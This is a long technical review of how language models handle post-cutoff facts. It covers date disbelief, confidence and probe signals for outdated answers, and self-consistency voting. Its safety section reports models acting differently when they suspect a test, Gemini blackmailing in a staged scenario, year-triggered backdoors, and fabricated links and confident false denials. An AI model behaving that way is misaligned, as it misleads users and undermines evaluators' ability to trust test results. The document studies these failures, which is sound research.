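This is encouraging, but the test is easier than the governor question, where the model has an outdated answer and may have good reason to be confident in it.

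The date when Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge appears to end depends on the type of fact. Its accuracy on financial values fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming to know them until early 2023, seven quarters later. On the news questions in *LLMLagBench*, it did well until early 2023. These estimates also depend on how large a fall in accuracy counts as the end of knowledge. Changing this threshold widened the gap between the end of GPT-4o's knowledge and the end of its claims from one quarter to six.

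Qian and colleagues then added a sentence telling the model to assume an earlier date and answer as it would have on that day. The share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. Llama 3.3 70B stopped claiming to know the outcome and was just as accurate as before, while DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to know it more often. As with verb tense, the date in the context mostly changed what the models said they knew and left what they had learned in place.

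### When a model rejects the present

Including the date in a model's context does not help if the model treats the date as false. Some models show *date disbelief*, which means they treat genuine material from after their training cutoff as fiction, forgery or part of a test.

The best-known case involves Gemini 3, which Google released on November 18, 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher with early access, told the model that the year was 2025. It rejected this and suggested that he was playing a trick. When he showed it news articles, Wikipedia entries and image search results, it replied that they were AI-generated and cited small details as proof. Karpathy then noticed that he had left the Google Search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and acknowledged that he was right. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the account in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence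 With No Spine*.

Karpathy added that he may have had an early version with an out-of-date system prompt. If so, the prompt may have given the model the wrong date, which would make the refusal less strange. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ran only through 2024, which probably also contributed.

Other users had already described the same behavior in a thread on Google's developer forum, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. One said that when they shared a security camera picture, the model replied that the year on it was wrong. Another found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct date on Google's consumer website but not in AI Studio, the company's site for developers. A third suggested that the consumer version could look up the date with a tool.

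Search does not always fix this. One user whom Mowshowitz cites found that Gemini 3 doubted the date in a substantial share of coding sessions and sometimes doubted web search results too. Users have also posted excerpts of the model's reasoning from February 2026 in which it labels real search results as satire, simulation or alternate history. It then gives a normal, correct answer, so anyone who reads only the answers would miss most of these cases.

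### "That didn't happen"

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. WIRED asked several chatbots about it shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, according to the excerpt in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." The chatbot from Perplexity, a search company, suggested that reports of the capture came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Claude and Google's chatbot got the news right, as Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*.

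This failure differs from Karpathy's case, because he had given Gemini a lot of evidence, while ChatGPT had only the user's question. WIRED used a version with a training cutoff of September 2024, so its built-in knowledge held no evidence either way about January 2026. ChatGPT's answer treated the event's absence from its training data as evidence against it, which would be reasonable for an event of this size in 2022 but not for one after the cutoff.

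WIRED called such answers expected behavior for models with a training cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) instead attributes them to the automatic system that decides when to search. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in that time. Perplexity similarly said its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used less computing power on it.

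News coverage had grown in those two days, which may have made a search more likely. But two other chatbots had found the story on the first morning, so the missing search is probably the main cause. It doesn't explain why the answer was a confident denial, because a model that has not searched can say that the event would fall after its cutoff and that it has not checked. CJR warns that a confident denial may persuade users that someone has deceived them.

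### Tracing the habit to fine-tuning

These stories show that date disbelief happens, but not how often or why. Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team measured it with 800 prompts that ask a model to summarize documents dated 2026, and then looked for its source in the training process.

The team swapped parts of one model's training for parts of another's. Gemini 3 Flash had the trait after fine-tuning, and Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, did not. The team trained several copies of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on the same 10,000 requests from Olmo's fine-tuning data, with different responses for each copy.

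The trained copy showed date disbelief when a larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the training responses, but not when they came from Olmo's own data. The base model and the requests were identical, so the responses must have made the difference. Copies trained on responses from two Chinese models, GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.5, also tended to match the model that wrote their responses. In random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's responses, date disbelief increased smoothly with Gemini's share.

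The swap is evidence against the tense-implied year as the main cause, although a model whose sense of the present comes from old text might find 2026 implausible. Both copies started from the same base model, with the same habits of tense, but only one rejected the date.

The team next picked out the requests that mention dates, roughly 5% to 10% of the data, and changed the responses to them separately from the rest.

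| Requests that mention dates | All other requests | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses | Olmo's responses | Present |
| Olmo's responses | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Almost unchanged |

Training on Gemini's responses to date-related requests was enough to cause the trait, and replacing those responses with Olmo's was enough to prevent it. Deleting them barely helped. The team thinks this is because the trait fits with the rest of Gemini's responses, so a model trained on the rest still develops it. They can't say whether the model learns a general character from the remaining responses or picks up milder versions of the same behavior.

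The fine-tuning experiment with OLMo2-1B had a similar result. After training on examples without years, the model still named a year with complete consistency. Deleting examples leaves a model without guidance on a point, so it falls back on what it learned elsewhere. To change the behavior, a developer needs examples of the right response, such as a summary that treats a 2026 document as an ordinary recent one.

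The team presents these results as preliminary, and they cover only one base model and a small fine-tuning set. They do show that date disbelief persisted after Gemini 3's first release. The later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on it than the models trained on its responses.

Date disbelief also occurs in models other than Gemini. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post ran a quick test of Google's open models Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B against Qwen3.5-27B, and found date disbelief in the Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen. In 2026, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that the model had invented web links for a text on current events, and that its explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. None of these tests includes a model from the second half of 2026, such as Gemini 3.8 Flash or GPT-6 Astra.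 More knowledge of 2026 would make date disbelief less likely for that year, but the same problem will arise with documents from 2027 and 2028.

### Why it matters for safety

Safety tests are only useful if a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. Developers already worry that models can recognize tests, and Drew reports in *AI Evaluators Struggle with Models That Know When They're Being Tested* that models are getting better at it. A model that doesn't believe the current date has a different problem, because it mistakes real use for a test or a story.

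Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, and the messages are dated two years after the model's cutoff. If the dates lead the model to treat the mailbox as fiction, it may take a drastic step that it would avoid if it thought real people could get hurt. Or it may be extra careful because it expects to be graded, then become less careful once a web search shows that the situation is real. A test would miss that change, because the model behaves well as long as it suspects a test. Unfamiliar dates are also an unusually common reason for a model to doubt that a situation is real, since every conversation after the cutoff has one.

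Van Adrichem and colleagues cite earlier research in which an attacker can trigger hidden behavior in a model by changing the year it treats as the present.

There is little direct evidence that models behave worse when they disbelieve the date. Mowshowitz thinks Gemini 3's suspicion that it is being evaluated plausibly contributes to its errors and misbehavior, but he gives no measurements. In a comment on the DeepMind post, another reader describes a single case from AI Village, a public experiment with agents, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that an adversary was manipulating its environment.

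The closest thing to a test is Google DeepMind's own experiment, which also studied Gemini's tendency to blackmail people in a staged scenario. The team attributes the blackmail to a readiness to play roles, which resembles the worry that models treat real situations as fiction. But the blackmail and the date disbelief had different sources. Gemini's responses to role-playing requests were enough to cause blackmail, and many other parts of its data also increased it, including one set that made up less than 1% of the total. Only the requests that mention dates had a strong effect on date disbelief. A developer who corrects a model's handling of dates should therefore not expect the blackmail to stop as well.

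## Can a model's confidence show that an answer is out of date?

A model that accepts today's date still needs a way to identify which of its stored answers may be out of date. Searching the web for every answer is slow and costly, so developers want a signal that shows which ones to check. Confidence is the obvious candidate, and researchers measure it in several ways.

### The usual signals

*Token probability* is the probability a model gives to the next word, or piece of a word, in its answer. *Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads probability over the alternatives. If a model gives "Wolf" 90% and two other names 5% each, the entropy is about 0.57 bits, while three equally likely names would give 1.58 bits. A *stated percentage* is a number the model writes when someone asks for its confidence.

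For the fourth measure, *P(True)*, a developer shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability the model assigns to "true". The measure is best known from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*.

These signals can work well on facts that stay the same. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compares them on 99 trivia questions. Stated percentages had an AUROC of 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, while P(True) had 0.92 and 0.96, respectively. These figures are rough because the models made only nine and eight errors. Asking about the same answer in different words also moved 4% to 9% of the scores across an 80% threshold.

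Other models give no useful signal. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested the small model that Apple offers to app developers. Its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Fine-tuning may be part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models are significantly worse calibrated than base models when asked for their confidence. Confidence stated after answering is usually a little better calibrated than confidence stated beforehand, according to *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026).

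There is much less evidence on facts that change, and recent model reports contain no calibration figures to start from. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's report was the last major one to include calibration curves.

### Do models know which kinds of fact change?

Confidence could still help if models were less sure about the kinds of fact that change. *MuLan* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested this with facts from Wikidata, a public database. Some facts, such as a person's native language, had one fixed answer. Others, such as a country's neighbors, had several fixed answers, and the rest had answers that change over time.

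The probability Llama-2 gave to the first token of its answer averaged 0.55 on fixed facts with one answer, 0.41 on fixed facts with several, and 0.28 on changeable facts. The chat version showed the same order but a much smaller drop, from 0.88 to 0.79. Having several possible answers can't explain the whole drop, because Llama-2 was more confident on fixed facts with several answers, such as neighbors, than on changeable ones. But it was also much less accurate on changeable facts, so its lower confidence may only reflect that it had learned them less well.

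Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* and again found lower confidence on changeable facts. But for the newer Gemma 3 12B, average confidence was nearly the same on changeable facts (0.77) as on facts with several fixed answers (0.78).

On a different dataset, DynamicQA, four models were slightly *more* confident about changeable facts. That reversal is weak evidence, because DynamicQA classifies facts by how often people edited them on Wikipedia. More than half of its changeable facts had only two edits, which could be corrections. Some of its questions, such as who directed a film, have answers that don't change.

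A model's internal activations may contain information about whether a fact can change, even when its confidence hardly reflects this. Fierro and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations, to separate changeable facts from facts with several fixed answers. Its accuracy was 74% to 88% on relations that were not in its training data. A classifier given only the wording of the sentences reached 60%.

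Asking a model whether an answer will change works better than reading its confidence. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected 4,757 questions, many from users of a chat assistant, and asked 12 models whether each answer would stay the same. On a measure that combines precision and recall, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.88 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.81, while random guessing would score 0.64. A small classifier trained for the task reached 0.91. Entropy and a related measure of uncertainty had correlations of only 0.17 to 0.35 with whether the answer changes.

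Pletenev and colleagues then tested whether their classifier could help predict which of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct. The results were mixed, but the test could not show the main benefit because it used older datasets with fixed reference answers. One dataset gives Beijing as the site of the next Winter Olympics, so an outdated answer could count as correct.

### Lowering confidence as time passes

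Knowing that a fact can change is only a start, because the risk also depends on how often it changes and how long ago the model's training data ended. A simple formula combines the two:

chance of change = 1 − exp(−rate × time)

The rate is the average number of changes per year, and time is the number of years since the training cutoff. The formula assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment. We can estimate the rate for an office by dividing the number of past handovers by the number of years the records cover.

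Suppose a club has changed its coach twice in five years, a rate of 0.4 changes a year. Eighteen months after the model's training cutoff, the chance that the coach is still the same is exp(−0.4 × 1.5), or about 55%. If the model's confidence in its answer was 95% at the cutoff, and that confidence was justified, its confidence should now be 0.95 × 0.55, or about 52%. The reduction should be much smaller for an office that changes hands once in 20 years.

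| Changes per year | Chance of change after 18 months | 95% confidence should fall to | Time until an even chance of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 45% | 52% | 1.7 years |
| 0.05 | 7% | 88% | 13.9 years |

The last column gives the fact's *half-life*, which is 0.693 divided by the rate. *HALO* (2025) estimates half-lives from past updates and uses them to remove facts from databases when their estimated validity falls below a threshold.

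Assuming a constant rate gives poor estimates for offices with fixed terms. If Pennsylvania changes governors about once every six years, the formula gives a 20% chance of a new governor between Llama-2's cutoff in September 2022 and January 2024. The real chance was close to 100%, because state law barred Tom Wolf from a third consecutive term. A model that takes the term limit into account can estimate the chance much more accurately than the formula.

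Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, trained small models to predict how long a fact stays true. One of these models gives a probability for each range of durations, from seconds to centuries. They multiplied a question-answering system's confidence by the predicted chance that the fact would stay true for longer than the time since the system was trained. If the system was 80% confident in an answer and the fact had a 50% chance of lasting that long, the adjusted confidence would be 40%.

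They tested this on 322 questions. The systems were trained on answers from 2018 and scored against the correct answers from 2021, by which time about half had changed. T5 answers from its weights, while DPR reads passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The table gives each system's expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Adjustment to confidence | ECE of T5 | ECE of DPR |
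|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Confidence set to zero for every changed fact | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Using predicted durations to adjust confidence cut the error roughly in half. But lowering confidence equally for every answer achieved about 63% of that improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. The duration-based adjustment left T5's AUROC at 0.77 and raised DPR's only from 0.63 to 0.65, so it mostly corrected the systems' general overconfidence and did little to show which answers were wrong.

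The method also ignores when a fact began. "The last Summer Olympics were in Athens" was true for four years, from 2004 to 2008, so in 2007 it had only one year left. A model trained in 2007 and used in 2009 would therefore keep too much confidence in the answer.

Zhang and Choi also gave the questions to GPT-4, which refused to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed and 79% of those whose answers had not. Someone relying on these refusals would avoid most outdated answers but also lose most correct ones.

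### A signal of change inside the model

Elbadry and colleagues looked for a more selective signal in the activations of six models from Meta, Mistral, Alibaba and Google. The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and training cutoffs from September 2022 to June 2024. They used 3,511 questions covering 1,342 facts about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and company owners. Each question named a year between 2010 and 2026.

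The researchers labeled each fact as changed or unchanged by comparing the holder at the model's cutoff with the holder listed in an April 2026 copy of Wikidata. The governorship of Pennsylvania counts as changed for Llama-2 but not for Llama 3.1, whose cutoff was December 2023.

They then trained a probe for each model to predict this label. The probe multiplies each activation at the start of the answer by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total is high, the probe predicts that the fact has changed. They trained on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest, so the probe could not do well on the test by memorizing the label for each fact.

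Changed facts appeared mostly in questions about later years, so the probes could also have used the year to predict the label. Their AUROCs were 0.94 to 0.98 across all years and 0.80 to 0.93 on only the questions about years after each model's cutoff. On those post-cutoff questions, methods based on correctness, uncertainty or consistency averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

The year in a question may still have helped the probes a little. Under the rule in the paper's appendix, a question counts as changed if the correct holder in the year asked about took office after the cutoff, so a question about 2026 is more likely to count as changed than one about 2024. However, removing years and other time words from the questions lowered the average AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.88, so the probes did not depend mainly on them.

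The usual signals fail partly because models can recall old names confidently. Elbadry and colleagues studied answers to questions about changed facts in which the model named someone who had left the role before its training cutoff. Flagging answers above the 80th percentile of entropy missed 55% of these outdated answers. About 31% of them had lower entropy than the median correct answer.

The small models also made up many answers about facts that had not changed, at least 1,611 of each model's 3,511 answers in the study. A model may be rightly unsure of such an answer, but a test for change counts its uncertainty as a false alarm. The near-chance scores therefore don't show that confidence is useless for finding errors in general. A larger model would probably make up fewer of these names, which could make its confidence a better guide to change. But it might also repeat outdated names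 with even more confidence.

### Is the signal separate from confidence?

The probe could just be detecting low confidence. To check this, Elbadry and colleagues trained other probes to predict whether the model was correct and how uncertain it was. Each probe's weights define a direction in activation space, so the researchers could measure how similar these directions were.

The change probe's direction was almost perpendicular to the other two, with cosines of at most 0.09 in absolute value, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. This alone is weak evidence, because even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

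A better test removes the correctness and uncertainty directions from the activations and retrains the change probe. Its AUROC moved by at most 0.002, and removing ten directions for either property moved it by at most 0.006. This is good evidence that the probe uses information other than correctness and uncertainty, although the tests cover only what a weighted sum can detect.

The probe also does more than recognize old names. For all six models, its average score was negative for outdated answers about facts that had not changed since the cutoff, such as Llama-2's answer about Dynabook, and positive when the model named a former holder and the fact had changed since the cutoff.

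A second probe separated outdated names from apparently fabricated ones, with AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.99. But the evidence is limited for some models. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, for example, gave only 18 outdated answers of the type used. These comparisons also leave out answers like "Wolf", which named the person who held the office at the cutoff, as one would expect from a model that learned its facts well.

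### How can a model anticipate a change it never saw?

Since the weights are frozen, the probe has to predict the change from what the model learned before its cutoff. It could use how often that kind of fact usually changes, since football clubs replace coaches more often than companies change owners. It could also use news from before the cutoff, such as a planned election, an expiring contract or a coach's losing streak.

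Elbadry and colleagues compared the probe with the rate formula to see whether the probe had learned only how often facts change. On the 92% of questions about facts with at least one recorded change before the cutoff, the formula had an AUROC of 0.71 and the probe 0.91. The other facts had an estimated rate of zero, so the formula could not rank them, but the probe reached 0.78.

The probe also did better on facts that appear more often near dates in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Its AUROC was 0.95 for the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions and 0.78 for the quarter with the fewest. This pattern fits the idea that the probe relies on clues from before the cutoff, though Dolma is only a stand-in for the models' training data. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) found that models do connect facts with dates, giving a fact the highest probability when the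 prompt mentions a date on which it was true.

Some models may simply have been trained on text about the changes, because stated cutoffs can be wrong and training data may include a few later pages. Elbadry and colleagues allowed for an error of up to 12 months in the cutoff by discarding training facts with uncertain labels, and the AUROC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 on a larger set of relations. This shows that a developer doesn't need the exact cutoff to train a probe, but it doesn't rule out that the models' training data covered the changes, because the test facts stayed the same.

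The researchers also took pairs of models with different cutoffs and asked both models the same questions about facts that changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher probe score in 97.5% to 99.8% of comparisons. One pair had cutoffs only three months apart. Since the questions were the same, their wording can't explain the difference.

However, this control is weaker than it looks from the percentages. Each model had its own probe, trained on labels that depended on that model's cutoff, so the scores could differ because of the labels. A better control would also train a probe on the later model's activations with the earlier model's labels. If that probe worked equally well, the signal would depend little on where each model's knowledge ends.

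The comparisons also used up to 985 questions per pair, more than a test set of one-fifth of the data would contain. If the probes scored facts they had trained on, memorized labels may have raised the result.

Most of the study uses four relations, chosen partly because their holders change often. The researchers later added 14 more, including honors, ranks and corporate structure. Probes trained on 17 relations and tested on the remaining one averaged an AUROC of 0.82, while probes trained on the original four averaged 0.79 on the 14 new ones. The signal therefore carries over to new kinds of fact with some loss, but the researchers did not test prices, laws or software.

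It also did not test any model above 9 billion parameters or with a training cutoff after June 2024. A frontier model of late 2026 has far more information about term limits and contracts, which could make its signal stronger, but results from six small models can't show whether it does. The method also requires someone to supply up-to-date answers for the facts used to train the probe. If a question contains no date, its score stays the same as time passes, even though the answer is increasingly likely to have changed.

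### Choosing which answers to look up

A signal that can't settle whether a fact has changed can still help a system choose which answers to check. Zhang and Choi had T5 answer each question from its weights, then used a retrieval system to look up the answer in a newer copy of Wikipedia if the predicted chance of a change was at least 50%. They looked up 46% of the questions this way. Accuracy was 20.5%, compared with 17.4% for T5 alone and 19.6% when the retrieval system answered everything. The combined system got only about three more of the 322 questions right than constant retrieval did, but it used fewer than half as many lookups.

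Elbadry and colleagues simulated a system that could check only 20% of its answers. They ranked the questions by each signal and looked up the highest-scoring ones in Wikidata.

| Signal used to choose lookups | Outdated facts found with a 20% budget |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings across repeated answers) | 24% |
| Correctness probe | 29% |
| Entropy of the first token | 45% |
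| Rate formula | 49% |
| Change probe | 63% |

Entropy could have found 45% despite an AUROC close to chance for detecting change if it ranks some changed facts very high and others very low. For example, a model may be unsure when it makes up a new coach's name but very sure when it repeats the old coach's name, so lookups based on entropy would catch the made-up name and miss the outdated one.

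The change probe's advantage also depends on a fact's history. Among facts with no recorded change before the cutoff, the probe found 48% of the outdated ones and entropy found 44%, while the rate formula did no better than random choice.

The accuracy figures from this simulation are hard to interpret. Checking a random 20% of answers gave 71.7% accuracy, which implies that about 65% were right before any checks. But in the study's counts, fewer than a quarter of each model's answers fall into categories that could be correct. The two figures seem to describe different sets of questions, so the reported improvement to 76.5% with the change probe may not apply to the full set.

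A second test included P(True) and covered only answers that named a real current or former holder. With the same 20% budget, the change probe found an average of 66% of the outdated errors across four models, and P(True) found 32%. The probe's advantage varied widely between models. It found 84% of the errors for Qwen 2.5, compared with 38% for the next best signal, but only 54% for Llama 3.1, compared with 46%.

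In the budget simulation, every lookup returned the correct answer. A real search can return an old page or nothing useful, and an agent also has to decide when to search. The change probe requires access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to users of closed models. Anyone with a public record of past changes can use the rate formula, which found almost half of the outdated facts without any information from the model.

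## Do self-consistency methods penalize correct updates?

*Self-consistency* methods involve asking a model the same question several times and treating agreement among its answers as a sign of truth. They don't require access to the model's activations or a list of correct answers. How they treat a fact that has changed depends on how often the model gives the new answer.

### How the methods work

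Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced *majority voting* in 2022. A developer asks a model the same question many times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that its reasoning varies. The developer then counts only the final answers and returns the most common one. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% of a set of school math problems with one attempt per problem and 74.4% with a vote over 40 attempts.

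*SelfCheckGPT*, which Potsawee Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, checks longer texts. The model writes a passage and then answers the same request several more times. The method measures how well the extra responses support each sentence in the passage. A sentence with little support is probably fabricated.

*Semantic entropy*, from Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues (2023), gives each question one score. The method samples several answers, groups those that imply each other, such as "Wolf" and "The governor is Tom Wolf", and calculates the entropy of the groups. If ten answers all have the same meaning, the entropy is zero and the answer looks reliable. If they have ten different meanings, the entropy is 3.3 bits and the model is probably guessing.

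All three methods assume that a model's wrong answers vary from sample to sample while the correct answer recurs. When that holds, a vote can select the right answer even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. If its errors are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, then in a vote of 40 the right answer gets about 12 votes and each wrong one about 4.

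Arithmetic errors often vary across samples because there are many ways to make a mistake, but outdated answers don't. If a model was trained during Wolf's eight years as governor of Pennsylvania, his name appeared in many places in its training data. Every sample draws on the same stored fact, so the model repeats "Wolf" for the same reason it would repeat a true answer.

### A vote on the governor

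Suppose a developer gives an outdated model some extra training on news from 2023. Asked who governs Pennsylvania, it now answers "Shapiro" 30% of the time and "Wolf" 70% of the time. A single sample is right 30% of the time. In a vote of 11, "Shapiro" needs at least six votes, and the chance of that is:

sum over k = 6 to 11 of C(11, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(11 − k) ≈ 0.08

The vote cuts the model's accuracy from 30% to 8%, and a vote over 41 samples would cut it to 0.4%. Similarly, a support check that accepts a claim only when at least half the samples agree with it will usually reject "Shapiro" and accept "Wolf".

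| State of the model | Share of "Shapiro" | Vote of 11 is right | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully outdated | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| Partly updated | 30% | 8% | 0.88 bits |
| Mostly updated | 70% | 92% | 0.88 bits |
| Fully updated | 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The fully outdated model and the fully updated one both have zero entropy, so they look equally reliable. As the model starts to learn the new answer, its entropy rises and it looks less reliable. A system that withheld answers above 0.5 bits would return "Wolf" at first, withhold answers once "Shapiro" passed 11% of the samples, and return "Shapiro" once it passed 89%. Withholding is reasonable in that middle range, since a model split between two names should look the answer up. The system's error is accepting the model's answers before the update, when they are always wrong.

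In the third row the shares are reversed, and voting raises accuracy from 70% to 92% by removing the leftover "Wolf" answers. Self-consistency methods therefore penalize minority answers, whether old or new. They penalize a correct update only while the model gives it less often than the old answer.

### How often is the new answer in the minority?

Self-consistency methods can penalize a correct update only if the model has learned something about the change, because otherwise it has no new answer to penalize. For models whose training data ended before the change, Elbadry and colleagues found that consistency methods were near chance at detecting changed facts.

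Li and Goyal (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Memorization vs. Reasoning*. They invented 1,000 updates to facts about real companies, people and places, wrote five fictitious news articles about each update, and trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these articles along with real news. They then asked each model to choose between the new fact, the old fact and two misleading options.

After ordinary further training, Llama chose the new fact for 17% of the questions and the old one for 67% when it reasoned before each answer. With a training method that Li and Goyal designed for the purpose, it chose each for about 45%. Both models chose the old fact more often than the new one with every training method Li and Goyal tried.

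These are shares of different questions, not of repeated answers to one question. A model could give the new answer every time for some facts and the old answer every time for others, and then voting would change nothing. The results show that the old answer often wins after training on news, but not how often repeated answers to a single question split 70–30.

A split may also be temporary. *Can an Agent Rethink What It Knows?* (2026) tracked a model as it learned new values for facts that had changed, under two training schedules. After eight training steps, the model still gave the old value in 174 of 192 answers under one schedule and 166 of 192 under the other. Most cases had switched for good by step 16, and after 32 steps the model never gave the old value.

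After some updates, a model gives the new answer much more often than the old one, so a majority vote over its answers would usually favor the update. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) reports that after a single edit to the weights of a small Qwen model, the old answer returned on fewer than 10% of reworded questions.

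In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and then continued training them on sentences that all gave a new answer. The models almost stopped producing the old answer, so a vote would return the new one. But when asked separately whether each answer was correct, they accepted both. This kind of yes-or-no check doesn't penalize the update, but it doesn't catch the outdated answer either.

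Davidson and colleagues think the models accept both the old and new answers because the training text never said that the old one had stopped being true. Real news often leaves this out too. The researchers found a weaker form of the effect in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3, using the weekly Billboard song chart. These models rejected a random top-ten song more reliably than one that had held the same position a week earlier or later.

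In models that people use, a lasting split is most likely for changes in the last year or so before the training cutoff. Fabre and colleagues found that models learn these changes poorly, but they did not sample repeated answers.

### Errors that repeat

There is much more evidence that models repeat wrong answers about things that don't change. In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues defined a *self-consistent error* as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same across 15 further samples. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

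For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. The definition of self-consistent errors nearly guarantees this low score, because it selects errors whose meaning doesn't vary across samples, and right answers can hardly vary less. The declines in other methods are more informative. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is correct, fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and a probe trained on similar questions fell from 0.92 to 0.79.

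Reasoning before answering can make errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, which can answer with or without a chain of reasoning from the same weights. For each problem, he calculated the chance that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same:

C = sum over wrong answers *a* of n_a(n_a − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

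Here n is the number of wrong samples and n_a is the number of those that gave answer *a*. If a model is wrong six times, giving the same answer four times and two other answers once each, C is 12/30, or 0.4. With reasoning on, average C rose in all ten comparisons across five sets of math, science and general knowledge questions. On one math set, it rose from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger model.

This did not make voting clearly worse overall, because reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of problems where fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. On the main math set, voting captured about a quarter of the possible improvement for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning may not improve accuracy in the same way when a fact is outdated, since it can't supply a name the model never read.

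Weighting each vote by the model's confidence did not help either. Althoubi tried 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset, and none reliably beat a plain vote.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured how voting harms accuracy on individual questions. He drew 64 samples for each of 198 graduate-level science questions from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The largest drop for Qwen was 47 percentage points. The same arithmetic produces the 22-point drop in the governor example.

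Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34% to 37% for Qwen and from 27% to 31% for Llama, because voting helped a lot on some questions. A developer who looked only at the average would miss the losses. If only a small part of a test covered recent changes, voting could lower the model's accuracy on that part and still raise its overall score.

Bahuguna also found that when one of Qwen's samples disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically still gave its chosen letter at least hundreds of millions of times the probability of the next option. The reasoning before the letter had already determined the choice. A minority answer that is a correct update may therefore look just as confident as the outdated majority, so a developer can't use this measure to tell them apart.

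### Tests that include changing facts

None of those three studies used facts that change. The closest test of voting on such facts is in *Do I Really Know?* (2026), by Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues. They tested a rule that makes a model decline to answer when its samples disagree. They compared its effect on three sets of questions whose answers mostly stay the same with its effect on FreshQA, which includes many questions about recent or changing facts. The table shows the share of correct answers among the questions that each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 answered.

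| Questions | 2B model: without and with the rule | 9B model: without and with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 58.9% → 75.2% | 77.8% → 86.7% |
| HotpotQA | 31.4% → 47.5% | 44.2% → 55.9% |
| Natural Questions | 40.4% → 53.8% | 53.5% → 62.3% |
| FreshQA | 37.3% → 46.6% | 50.0% → 54.8% |

The rule helped least on FreshQA, which is consistent with models repeating outdated answers that then pass the check. But FreshQA also includes questions whose answers don't change and questions with false premises, so outdated answers may not fully explain the result.

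On FreshQA, the rule withheld 17% of the smaller model's right answers and 9% of the larger model's, smaller shares than on HotpotQA or Natural Questions. If the rule penalized correct updates heavily, these shares should have been unusually high. This is only weak evidence against a large penalty, because the models came out in 2024 and the questions were from a November 2025 release, so the models probably knew few of the newest answers.

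No study appears to have directly tested whether self-consistency methods penalize correct updates. Such a test would sample a partly updated model many times on each question and compare the accuracy of a single sample with that of a vote, separately for changed and unchanged facts. For now, the case for a penalty rests on the arithmetic of voting and on separate findings that models often still give old answers after an update and that voting suppresses minority answers.

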